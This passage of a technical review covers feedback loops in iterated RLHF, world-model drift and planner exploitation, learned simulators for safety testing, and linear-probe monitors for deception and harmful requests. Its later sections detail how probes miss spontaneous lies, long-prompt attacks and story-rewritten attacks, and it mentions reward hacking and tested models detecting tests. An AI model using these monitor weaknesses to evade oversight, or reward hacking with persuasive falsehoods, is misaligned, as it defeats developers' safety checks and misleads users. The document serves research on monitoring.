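Pooling provides both more labels and labels from later policies, and Wolf and colleagues' other data settings help to separate the two effects. A reward model trained only on the fourth round's labels had no more data than the first-round model but did much better, so labels on later policies' answers help by themselves. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, which suggests that the amount of data explains most of pooling's advantage over the latest labels alone. The first-round model was also short of data,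 since Gao and colleagues found that proxies needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. A single round with 4,000 labels on $\pi_1$'s answers would show how much of the improvement comes from repeated labelling.

Starting each round from the last trained policy worked badly. Once a policy had overoptimised, its answers were less varied, and a better reward model usually could not repair it. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between $\pi_1$ and the last policy gave steady improvement on average, but some badly overoptimised runs never recovered. Restarting from $\pi_1$ avoids carrying over the damage but discards what the policy has learned.

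Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing a fixed distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would raise the gold score by $c_2\,d\log k$, assuming that each round continues from where the previous one stopped and that the constants stay the same. Under this formula, the second round adds $0.69\,c_2d$ and the fourth adds $0.29\,c_2d$. Wolf and colleagues also saw diminishing returns, with little improvement after the third round for most settings. But in their experiments, the policies that continued from the previous round, as the formula assumes, did worst, so the resemblance doesn't confirm the formula.

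Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting. With pooled labels, the average proxy and gold scores moved closer, but at high KL divergences the distribution of proxy scores still moved away from the distribution of gold scores. Comparing only the averages would have missed part of this difference.

### Combining several reward models

A reward ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average or, more cautiously, their minimum. In the selection example, averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the true quality of the top-scoring sample out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the true quality is 1.97. If they share all of their error, the ensemble doesn't help.

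Wolf and colleagues built their ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70 million parameters, the average did no better than the newest model alone. With 160 million, both the average and the minimum came close to the results of pooled labels by the fourth round. All these models started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so they may have shared errors, and the older ones had never been trained on recent answers. An ensemble also has to run every member on every answer. Averaging the models' weights leaves only one model to run, and at the smaller size it worked about as well.

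### Stable reward models and good ones

Repeated relabelling might eventually reach a point where another round changes nothing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence the data they are later judged on. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining on the latest data means

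$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same parameters, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+(\mu+s\theta)X$, where $s$ is the strength of the feedback. With $\mu=s=0.2$, retraining gives $\theta=0.2$, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value $\mu/(1-s)=0.25$, where the forecasts match the true probabilities. But squared error is lowest at $\mu/(1-2s)=0.33$. Forecasts at that value are too confident, but they make the coin more biased and therefore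 easier to predict.

Retraining is sure to converge if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by a factor below 1. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Refitting to all past outcomes instead gives forecasts of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, which approach the optimal forecast of ½. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a wider class of problems. This is consistent with the advantage of pooled labels in iterated RLHF, though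 the proof doesn't cover neural reward models.

Wolf and colleagues point out the connection and explain why convergence isn't guaranteed. A small change in the reward model can lead reinforcement learning to a very different policy, so the data may change too much in response. A neural network's loss also isn't strongly convex in its parameters.

Even a stable reward model can produce a poor policy. Suppose answers come in three styles with true qualities 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. The policy learns to write only the second style. New labels on its answers confirm the score of 2, so the reward model is stable and has no error on the answers it receives. Its mistake about the third style persists because nobody labels those answers. Sampling some answers from other policies, or from $\pi_1$, would give the judges a chance to correct the mistake.

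Under stronger assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that they can also be far apart, and develop methods that aim for the optimum directly. For a reward model, however, even the performative optimum may be the wrong goal, because it minimises prediction error, whereas developers want good answers. A reward model could achieve a low error by steering the policy towards answers that are easy to score.

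### Updating the reward model at every step

Recent methods update the reward model during policy training instead of between long rounds. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the current policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and these are used to update the reward model before it supplies the rewards for the next policy update. The paper also describes R2M, another 2026 method, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states so that it can adapt with little computation as the policy changes.

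Such methods keep the reward model's training inputs current, but they don't necessarily add new information about quality. *The Flip Side of RLHF* uses a self-supervised method, whose training signal comes from the models' own outputs. If the reward model confidently overrates a type of answer, its own scores provide no signal for correcting the error. Human labels can correct it if the judges recognise it.

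The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that updating the reward model and the policy together reduces the shift that occurs with a fixed reward model, but warns that the two may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Persuasive but false answers are a plausible example. If judges prefer them, every new round of labels supports the reward model's high scores for them, and its measured error on the policy's answers can be close to zero.

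## World models: predictions fed back and planners that find their errors

A world model receives its own predictions as input, as a stack of transcoders does, and like a reward model, it can be used with an optimiser that searches for its errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing resources. An agent can use such a model to test actions before taking them, or to learn from imagined experience. In many recent world models, an encoder compresses each image into a short vector called a latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state instead of pixels.

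### One-step training and rollouts

For a world model that outputs a single estimate of the next state, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, write the one-step training loss as

$$L_{\text{1-step}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})\sim\mathcal D}\,\big\|\hat f(s_k,a_k)-s_{k+1}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of recordings and $\hat f$ the world model. Every input $s_k$ is a real state. To look three steps ahead from a real state $s_0$, the model has to run on its own output:

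$$\hat s_1=\hat f(s_0,a_0),\qquad \hat s_2=\hat f(\hat s_1,a_1),\qquad \hat s_3=\hat f(\hat s_2,a_2)=\hat f\big(\hat f(\hat f(s_0,a_0),a_1),a_2\big).$$

This is a rollout, and only its first prediction has a real state as input. The error then follows the recursion with a multiplier described earlier, so the one-step loss alone can't predict it. Li and colleagues compared three world models on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. After one step their mean squared errors were similar, at 0.19, 0.26 and 0.28. After 100 steps they were 0.45, 25.6 and 11.0. (The first model avoids recursion altogether.)

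The one-step loss also allocates training effort poorly because it weights every transition equally, although an early error passes through more steps than a late one. If each step enlarges errors by 10%, an error on the first of 50 steps affects the final state about 107 times as much as an equal error on the last.

### Drift and exploitation

Drift is the growth of error during a rollout whose actions are fixed in advance, such as recorded actions. A different failure occurs when a planner or policy chooses actions because the model overestimates how well they will work.

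A common planner is the cross-entropy method. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) uses a version that samples 300 action sequences and predicts where each would lead. The planner keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal and samples new sequences similar to those. After several repetitions, the robot carries out the best sequence. If the model wrongly predicts that some odd movement reaches the goal, this search will tend to find that movement.

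*WALL-SS* (2026), a video world model for robots from the company X Square Robot, illustrates how such errors arise. People who demonstrate a task usually succeed, so in the recordings the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. A model can learn that closing the gripper is enough to lift an object, and then generate a video in which a cup slides across a visible gap into the gripper. A planner could exploit this by closing the gripper early. One wrong prediction is enough, and the video may look sharp and consistent throughout.

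Let $J(a)$ be the true value of a plan $a$ and $\hat J(a)$ its value according to the model. If $\hat a$ is the planner's choice and $a^*$ the best plan, then $\hat J(\hat a)\ge\hat J(a^*)$, and therefore

$$J(a^*)-J(\hat a)\;\le\;\big[\hat J(\hat a)-J(\hat a)\big]+\big[J(a^*)-\hat J(a^*)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the model overrates the chosen plan, and the second is how much it underrates the best one. Replaying recorded actions measures drift but normally not these two errors, because the recordings don't contain either plan. Measuring the first requires carrying out the chosen plan and comparing the result with the prediction.

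Even without a planner, unfamiliar actions make predictions worse. Li and colleagues trained their non-recursive model on a simulated humanoid controlled mostly by a skilled policy. The model's normalised error at 100 steps was 0.27 on actions similar to those in training and 0.61 on random ones.

A learned reward adds another set of errors that a policy can exploit. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, trained a robot policy on imagined rollouts and tried rewarding it with estimates of task progress from a model trained on a small set of expert demonstrations. Policies trained on these estimates did worse than those trained on a yes-or-no success signal, probably because the estimates were unreliable in states that experts don't visit. The success signal also came from a learned model, but that model's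 training data included imperfect runs.

### Self-correction and short rollouts

Both failures have a history in model-based reinforcement learning, which trains or plans with a learned model of the environment. In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Erik Talvitie analysed a method for reducing drift that he had proposed three years earlier:

1. Start the model and the real environment in the same state and give both the same actions.
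2. At each step, pair the model's predicted state with the real state that comes next.
3. Train the model to predict that real state from its own earlier prediction.

A model trained to predict the real next state from its own earlier predictions learns to undo its errors. Talvitie proved that this ability to self-correct is more closely related to planning performance than one-step error is. His algorithm's guarantees cover deterministic environments. If chance events take the model's run and the real run in different directions, the real next state is no longer a sensible correction.

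*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps rollouts short. Its method starts from a state stored during real experience, runs the model for $k$ steps with the current policy and adds the imagined steps to the policy's training data. Branching from many real states lets short rollouts cover a long task. Keeping rollouts short also limits how far a policy can exploit the model's errors before the next rollout starts from a real state.

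Their bound on the policy's true return $J(\pi)$, given its return under branched rollouts, is

$$J(\pi)\ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi)-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma^{k}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, is the discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The constant $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the real data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error under the current policy. The first two terms add up to $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$. Lengthening the rollout by one step therefore improves the guarantee as long as

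$$\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi>\varepsilon_m .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy change of $\varepsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model's error $\varepsilon_m$ is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more. A longer rollout helps only if the model's error is small compared with the change in the policy.

Only the bound's shape is informative, because its values are far too loose to predict performance. At 69 steps in this example, with $r_{\max}=1$, it allows a loss of about 1,690, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. Janner and colleagues used rollouts of 1 to 25 steps in their experiments, and short branched rollouts became standard practice.

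### Training on generated states

Current methods for reducing drift mostly extend Talvitie's idea. The simplest adds a rollout loss to the one-step loss. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a version for latent states $z_1,\dots,z_T$:

$$L=w_1L_{\text{1-step}}+w_2\sum_{j=2}^{T-1}\big\|\hat z_{j+1}-z_{j+1}\big\|_1 ,$$

where $\hat z_{j+1}$ comes from running the model from $z_1$ on the recorded actions, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. The second term trains the model on its own outputs, with the recorded states as targets.

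Tang and colleagues tested the effect of recursive training in a November 2026 comparison of three models. All three had the same architecture, and each model step covered five environment steps. The first model was trained on one-step predictions from real latent states. The other two received a sliding window of latent states in which their own predictions gradually replaced the real ones. One of these was trained with a loss on only the newest prediction in each window, and the other with a loss on every prediction in it.

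The researchers then replayed recorded actions from ten held-out runs of long household-style tasks for 100 environment steps. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels when the mean squared error becomes ten times smaller. They also trained a robot policy with each model.

| Training of the world model | PSNR at step 100 | Average PSNR | Policy success |
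|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 15.53 | 18.51 | 61.4% |
| Recursive, loss on newest prediction | 23.84 | 25.65 | 68.0% |
| Recursive, loss on all predictions | 25.22 | 27.90 | 71.2% |

In the example videos, the three models looked similar early on. From about step 50, the one-step model deviated substantially in several runs, and by step 100 its images were badly corrupted in all three examples from the long tasks. The recursively trained models degraded less.

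The evidence for better policies is less direct. Policy training used rollouts of only 50 steps, and the one-step model's drift became visible at about that point. The policy also takes the latent state as input, and each model learned its own encoder, so better latent states could explain part of the improvement. A policy that used the best model's latent states but learned by imitating experts, with no imagined rollouts, already reached 68.0%.

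Gao and Xu obtained the opposite result with a closely related model, LeWorldModel. Adding a rollout loss lowered its average planning success on four tasks from 85.8% to 79.0%. Success rose slightly on one navigation task but fell from 74% to 58% on a cube-moving task. Their planner used predictions only five model steps ahead, whereas Tang and colleagues ran their model for ten steps in policy training and twenty in their prediction test. Predictions may have drifted little over five steps, so the extra loss could have hurt planning more than it helped. Neither group tested this explanation.

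Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AR Forcing*, applied the idea to a diffusion model that predicts what a mobile robot's camera will show. A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give the model four real frames as context, along with the robot's next action.
2. Add noise to the recorded next frame and train the model to identify that noise.
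3. Subtract the estimated noise to obtain the model's estimate of the clean frame.
4. Drop the oldest frame from the context, append the estimate and continue with the next recorded frame as the target.

Training treats each appended estimate as a fixed input, so it does not adjust earlier predictions to improve later ones. Yang and colleagues call the method "DAgger-style", but the targets come from the recording, not from an expert's response to the generated frame. The generated contexts also contain smaller errors than those in use, because each training estimate starts from a noisy copy of the true frame, whereas in use the model starts from pure noise.

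On the outdoor dataset RECON, a measure of visual difference from the true frames fell from 0.533 to 0.463 at 16 seconds into the prediction. On HuRoN, an indoor dataset, it fell from 0.435 to 0.380 at four seconds but rose from 0.514 to 0.560 at 16. The training rollouts lasted 16 frames, or four seconds, so on HuRoN the benefit didn't extend far beyond the trained length. In planning on RECON, the trajectory error at four seconds fell from 3.25 to 1.69, but at 16 seconds it was 27.27 with either model. Training took 7.67 times as long per example.

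### Supervision in states the environment never reaches

When a model generates an impossible frame, such as one showing a cup halfway through a table, no next frame is correct, but the recorded next frame can still serve as the training target. If the generated frame differs only slightly from the real one, training on this target teaches the model to correct the error.

The recorded frame is a bad target when the generated frame shows a different but possible event. Suppose the model generates a cup falling off a table, but in the recording the cup stays put. Training towards the recorded frame then teaches the model to return the fallen cup to the table. In a simulator for testing robots, such training could remove the accidents that the test should find. Scheduled sampling has the same flaw when used to train text models.

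*WALL-SS* trains its model on recorded targets in one stage and on scores for generated videos in the next. In the first stage, called dream forcing, an older copy of the model generates one or more clips, and the current model learns to predict the recorded clip that comes after them. In the second stage, the model generates several videos from the same start and robot actions. Two fixed scoring models rate how well the motion matches the actions and how consistent the scene remains over time and between cameras. Training then makes the higher-rated videos more likely.

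This second method can score a generated state without a record of what the real environment would have done. It raised a score for following the robot's commands from 0.264 to 0.290 and reduced a measure of visible jumps between clips from 0.118 to 0.104. However, the scoring models are reward models, so the world model can learn to exploit their errors. X Square Robot limits this with a KL penalty and continued training on real videos.

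Developers can collect real supervision for states that are possible but missing from the recordings. X Square Robot lets imperfect policies run until they make mistakes, and a human operator then takes over. Sometimes the operator first returns the robot to roughly where it was before the mistake, so the recordings show two different actions from nearly the same situation, with different results. The model learns from them that a gripper closing on air lifts nothing, which corrects an error that a planner might otherwise exploit.

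### Predicting several steps at once

A model can predict a distant state directly instead of feeding its own predictions back in, which prevents errors from building up through recursion. Li and colleagues' model takes a real state $s_t$ and a sequence of $K$ actions, and estimates $s_{t+K}$ without computing the states in between. Its training loss is the error at that endpoint, for $K$ up to 100. But the function it has to learn becomes harder as $K$ grows, which Li and colleagues describe as relocating the difficulty.

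To find out how much the architecture mattered, they took a recursive model trained on horizons of up to three steps and retrained it on horizons of up to 100. Its normalised error on the humanoid at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to the direct model's 0.27. The longer training horizon therefore accounts for most of the difference between the recursive and direct models. But the retrained model's one-step error rose from 0.14 to 0.34. These experiments measured prediction and did not test whether a robot acts better.

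Gao and Xu tested planning with a model that predicts the results of the first action, the first two actions, and so on up to five, each directly from the real starting state. Average success rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, and total planning time fell by about half. With seven random seeds, average success rose from 81.2% to 85.7%. Making the original model predict the result of all five actions in one step lowered success to 71.0%, so the gain depended on learning the intermediate results too.

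Direct prediction doesn't prevent exploitation, because the planner can still choose a sequence of actions unlike any in the recordings. Gao and Xu added a partial safeguard. Their planner can predict the same final state in two ways, directly or through an intermediate state, and penalise plans for which the two predictions disagree. This raised average success to 92.0%. The check would miss an error that affects both predictions equally.

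A compromise is to use fewer but longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* combines a model that takes short steps with one that takes long ones. The short-step model was more accurate for predictions up to one second ahead, but beyond about 1.5 seconds, one long step had a lower error than up to 16 short ones. The planner uses the long-step model to set an intermediate goal and the short-step model to reach it. This raised the success rate from 17% to 61% on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block when the goal was 75 steps away. Some of that gain probably comes from easier search, because the planner makes fewer decisions at each level.

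### Ensembles and long rollouts

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns entirely from existing recordings, so no new experience can reveal that it is exploiting the model's errors. Most methods therefore penalise unfamiliar actions and keep rollouts short. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) found that without such penalties, short rollouts can make this exploitation worse.

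The reason is that a short rollout has to end with an estimate of all later rewards. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the training target for the value of an action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat h_H,\pi(\hat h_H)),$$

where $\hat r$ are the imagined rewards and $Q$ is a learned estimate of what follows the history $\hat h_H$. The policy prefers actions that $Q$ overrates, and those overestimates then enter the next targets for $Q$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weight on $Q$ is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Long rollouts reduce this source of error, but they depend more heavily on the world model.

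Ni and colleagues made long rollouts workable with three measures:

- **A large ensemble.** They train 100 world models and use one of them, chosen at random, for each rollout. An action that exploits one model's error gains little on average unless many of the others share it.
- **Layer normalisation.** This rescales a network's internal activations to a fixed length. If there are $m$ activations and $W$ is the final weight matrix, the predicted average change in one step can't exceed $\sqrt m\,\|W\|$. The rollout can therefore move away from its start at most linearly. Without this measure, predicted states in one test began to grow out of control after about ten steps.
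- **A cut-off based on disagreement.** A rollout ends when the models' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded state and action.

Layer normalisation limits the size of the predictions but doesn't make them correct. The cut-off keeps rollouts out of regions where the models are known to be unreliable. On most tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, it let the longest quarter of rollouts run for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

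The average score on twelve standard walking and running datasets was 80.1, but it fell to 65.9 with only five models. Stopping rollouts earlier, when disagreement exceeded the 90th percentile of the recorded data, lowered the score to 22.5, and the value estimates were far too high. Janner and colleagues preferred short rollouts, which seems to contradict this result, but their policies kept collecting real experience that could correct both the model and $Q$. Their rollouts also had a preset length, whereas the cut-off here depends on the model's reliability in each state.

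Some tasks still require caution. The best cautious method scored 83.6 on the same twelve datasets, and on maze tasks the best cautious world-model method scored 64.9, against 28.8 for this method. Adding a small penalty for disagreement raised the score on one hopping-robot dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a developer who has only recordings. As with reward ensembles, shared errors remain. If every recording shows a successful grasp, all 100 models may predict success even when a grasp would fail.

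### Learned simulators in safety testing

Developers also use learned simulators to look for dangerous behaviour without risking real harm. In 2025, Google DeepMind used its video model Veo to test robot policies, including in scenes designed to provoke unsafe actions. For language models, the simulator is often another language model. In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the conversation.

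In these tests, the tested model and the simulator form a closed loop. A language model simulating a file system might list a file that the tested model deleted earlier. Developers then learn little from the tested model's reaction about how it would behave on a real computer, and the tested model may also infer from the inconsistency that it is in a test.

An early example, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to simulate tools such as email and banking software. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified would be valid real-world failures. Nobody ran the same cases with real tools, so this figure measures how plausible the failures seemed to reviewers.

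X Square Robot did compare simulated outcomes with real ones. Five versions of a robot policy, from weak to strong, each attempted six tasks, such as pouring water and putting a ring on a rod. They attempted each task from each of 20 starting arrangements, once on the real robot and once in the *WALL-SS* simulator, which received no real observations after the first image. The people who labelled the outcomes didn't know which policy they were judging, and they counted unrecoverable visual errors as failures.

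| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 240 | 28 |
| Real failure | 45 | 287 |

The outcomes agreed in 527 of 600 pairs. The simulator also ranked two versions of the policy correctly 89% of the time and identified the best version on four of the six tasks. Its errors tended to be optimistic. It showed 13.6% of real failures as successes, and it overestimated progress most when the policy was inserting one object into another. Physical contact remained its weak point despite the added recordings of failures.

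This accuracy is useful for comparing policies that often fail but not for estimating rare failures. Suppose a policy really fails 1% of the time and the error rates in the table still apply. The simulator would then show failures in about 11% of runs, and more than nine in ten of those would be false alarms. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that safety-critical failures may never appear in a model's training data, so the error rates might be worse for rare accidents.

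The five policies were also fixed during the comparison, so no optimiser was exploiting the simulator's mistakes. If developers trained a policy inside *WALL-SS* and then tested it there, it could succeed by relying on contacts that work in the simulator but would fail in reality. The simulator could then miss much more than 13.6% of real failures.

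## Monitors: fixed readers of a changing system

Developers use learned simulators to test a model before release and monitors to check it during use. Monitors are often linear probes that developers fit once and then leave unchanged. The text a probe is used on may differ from its training text, and the model that supplies its activations may change. Developers may also train the model on the probe's scores, which closes the loop.

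### How a linear probe learns

Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests as follows:

1. Choose a layer and run the model on 450 prompts labelled safe or unsafe.
2. For each prompt, average the layer's residual-stream vectors over the last eight tokens. This gives one vector $\mathbf x$ of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.
3. Standardise each number by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation.
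4. Find the weights $\mathbf w$ and offset $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy between the labels and

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\mathbf x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)}},$$

plus a penalty on large weights.

The probe's score is $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b$, so the model's activations $\mathbf x$ can change a great deal at right angles to $\mathbf w$ without changing the score.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. But a monitor with a fixed threshold may then start flagging everything.

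When a probe has far more weights than training prompts, many choices of $\mathbf w$ fit the training labels perfectly. The penalty favors small weights, which tends to spread them over all the features that correlate with the label. Suppose one coordinate is $+1$ for a true reply and $-1$ for a false one, and two others are $+1$ if the reply follows the user's instructions and $-1$ if it doesn't. If every true reply in the training data follows instructions and every false one doesn't, the fitted weights are proportional to $(1,1,1)$. A true reply that breaks an instruction has coordinates $(1,-1,-1)$ and gets a negative score, so a probe with perfect training accuracy labels it false.

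### Text the model did not write

Researchers often train deception probes on prepared statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) prompts Google's Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be honest or deceptive, then supplies a prepared factual statement as its reply. The paper fits probes to the resulting activations and tests them on replies that Gemma writes itself. Prepared text is easy to collect, but it is off-policy, and the model's activations may differ when it generates a lie itself.

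Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, varied who wrote the replies in their data. Each prompt contains a fact that an AI system might have reason to hide from the user, and is paired with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one version of the data, humans or other AI models wrote the replies. In another, the monitored Llama model wrote them, with instructions to deceive where necessary, and a second model checked the results. The researchers trained a probe on each version and tested each probe on both.

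With the threshold set to catch nearly all lies, the probe trained on other writers' text flagged more than half of the truthful replies written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the reverse case, at 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on Llama's own replies gave almost as many false alarms on the other writers' text. False alarms were lowest when the probe was both trained and tested on other writers' text, possibly because those replies were shorter and cleaner. The extra false alarms therefore come from the mismatch between training and use. Since a deployed monitor reads the model's own text, it needs to be trained on that text.

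Even text from the right model may contain the wrong kind of lie. A small share of the deceptive replies came without any instruction to deceive: 271 of 2,979 at 8 billion parameters and 122 of 2,928 at 70 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each of these with the truthful reply to the same prompt:

| Probe's training text | AUC, spontaneous lies, 8B | AUC, spontaneous lies, 70B |
|---|---|---|
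| Other writers' replies | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| The model's own replies | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The figures for instructed lies were between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold in use, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The spontaneous lies were much subtler than the instructed ones. Many worked by omission or selective framing, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. The low scores may therefore reflect replies that were only slightly or arguably deceptive, as well as a weak probe.

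von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many probes also fail on text the monitored model did write. They had three language models answer yes-or-no questions, both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers. They then placed the true and the false answer to each question after the same instruction to play the character, so that the instruction couldn't give the label away. Many of the eight existing probes they tested could no longer separate the answers.

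In that position, a true answer is also out of character and disobedient, and has low probability under the model. Further datasets tested these associations separately. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe must compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed them all after training on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with an instruction. This corresponds to adding inputs like $(1,-1,-1)$ to the example above.

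The association with likelihood may help explain the false alarms on text from an unfamiliar writer. A language model usually gives its own text a higher probability than another writer's, so a probe that relies partly on likelihood would also respond to authorship. Neither group tested this link directly.

Whether a role-playing model is lying depends on how one defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. Someone who wants to detect an intention to deceive could reasonably accept a probe that doesn't flag falsehoods told in role-play.

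When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information needed for detection. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes probes on a Llama model that transferred poorly to three other deception datasets. Restricting the probes' input to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, brought their performance close to that of probes trained on the new datasets. The original training data contained directions that transferred, but ordinary fitting also gave weight to others.

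Probes for harmful requests can rely on shortcuts too. According to *False Sense of Security* (2026), they learn trigger words and typical phrasing, and classifiers that use only short word sequences perform comparably. Tsatsos compared his probes with a text-only classifier on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. The probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the text classifier. On OR-Bench, a prompt set by other authors, the probes' AUCs dropped to 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier's was 0.64. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

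### Short prompts and long ones

Prompt length alone can make a probe fail, even without a change in the model or a feedback loop. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests, then tested them on requests surrounded by computer code, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. This is ordinary covariate shift, because the added code changes the input but not whether it contains a cyberattack request.

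| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each token of an attack scores 2 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 200-token attack by itself averages 2. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for code alone. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights learned in training. But even if it gave each attack token 100 times the weight of a code token, the code would still have 98% of the total weight.

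For each of several learned scores, MultiMax probes take the highest value across tokens instead of an average, which avoids dilution. But every extra token is then another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers the monitor 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens triggers it 59% of the time. The probe the group selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, which limits both problems.

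Training on long prompts also worked, but it was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The better architecture achieved similar accuracy from short prompts alone. The developers could design for this shift because they knew in advance how inputs in use would differ from those in training. Other shifts remained difficult. For example, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks when a language model rewrote them as part of a story.

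Kramár and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to a second language model. Sending about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. This helps only if the probe's score is near its threshold. In the averaging example, a long attack scores like plain code, so the system would never send it to the second model.

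### When the model changes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 types of routine update. The probes covered four properties of prompts: harmfulness, high stakes, personal information, and whether a model should refuse. For each property, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using a different random part of the data for each probe. Some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, update, property, layer and probe.

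Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of additional weights, which developers can keep separate or merge into the model. QLoRA trains these additional weights on top of a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and considered a probe unusable if its final AUC was below 0.70.

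| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
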